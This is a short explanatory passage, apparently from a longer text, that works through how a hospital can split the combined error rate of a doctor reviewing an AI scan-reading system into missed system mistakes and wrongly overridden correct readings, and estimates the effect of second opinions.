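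Without such connecting rules, the AI system's accuracy does not limit how accurate or inaccurate the pair can be. A doctor who reviews a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time could in principle correct every mistake or override every correct reading. But once the hospital has tested the pair, it can use the results for each part to decide what to fix. Of the 5.8 per cent of scans that the doctor and the system get wrong, 2 percentage points are the system's mistakes that the doctor missed, and 3.8 are correct readings that the doctor overrode. Training the doctor to catch every mistake would still leave 3.8 per cent of scans wrong. Asking for a second opinion before each override might do more. If it reduced wrong overrides from 4 to 1 per cent of correct readings without preventing any good overrides, the pair would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time.
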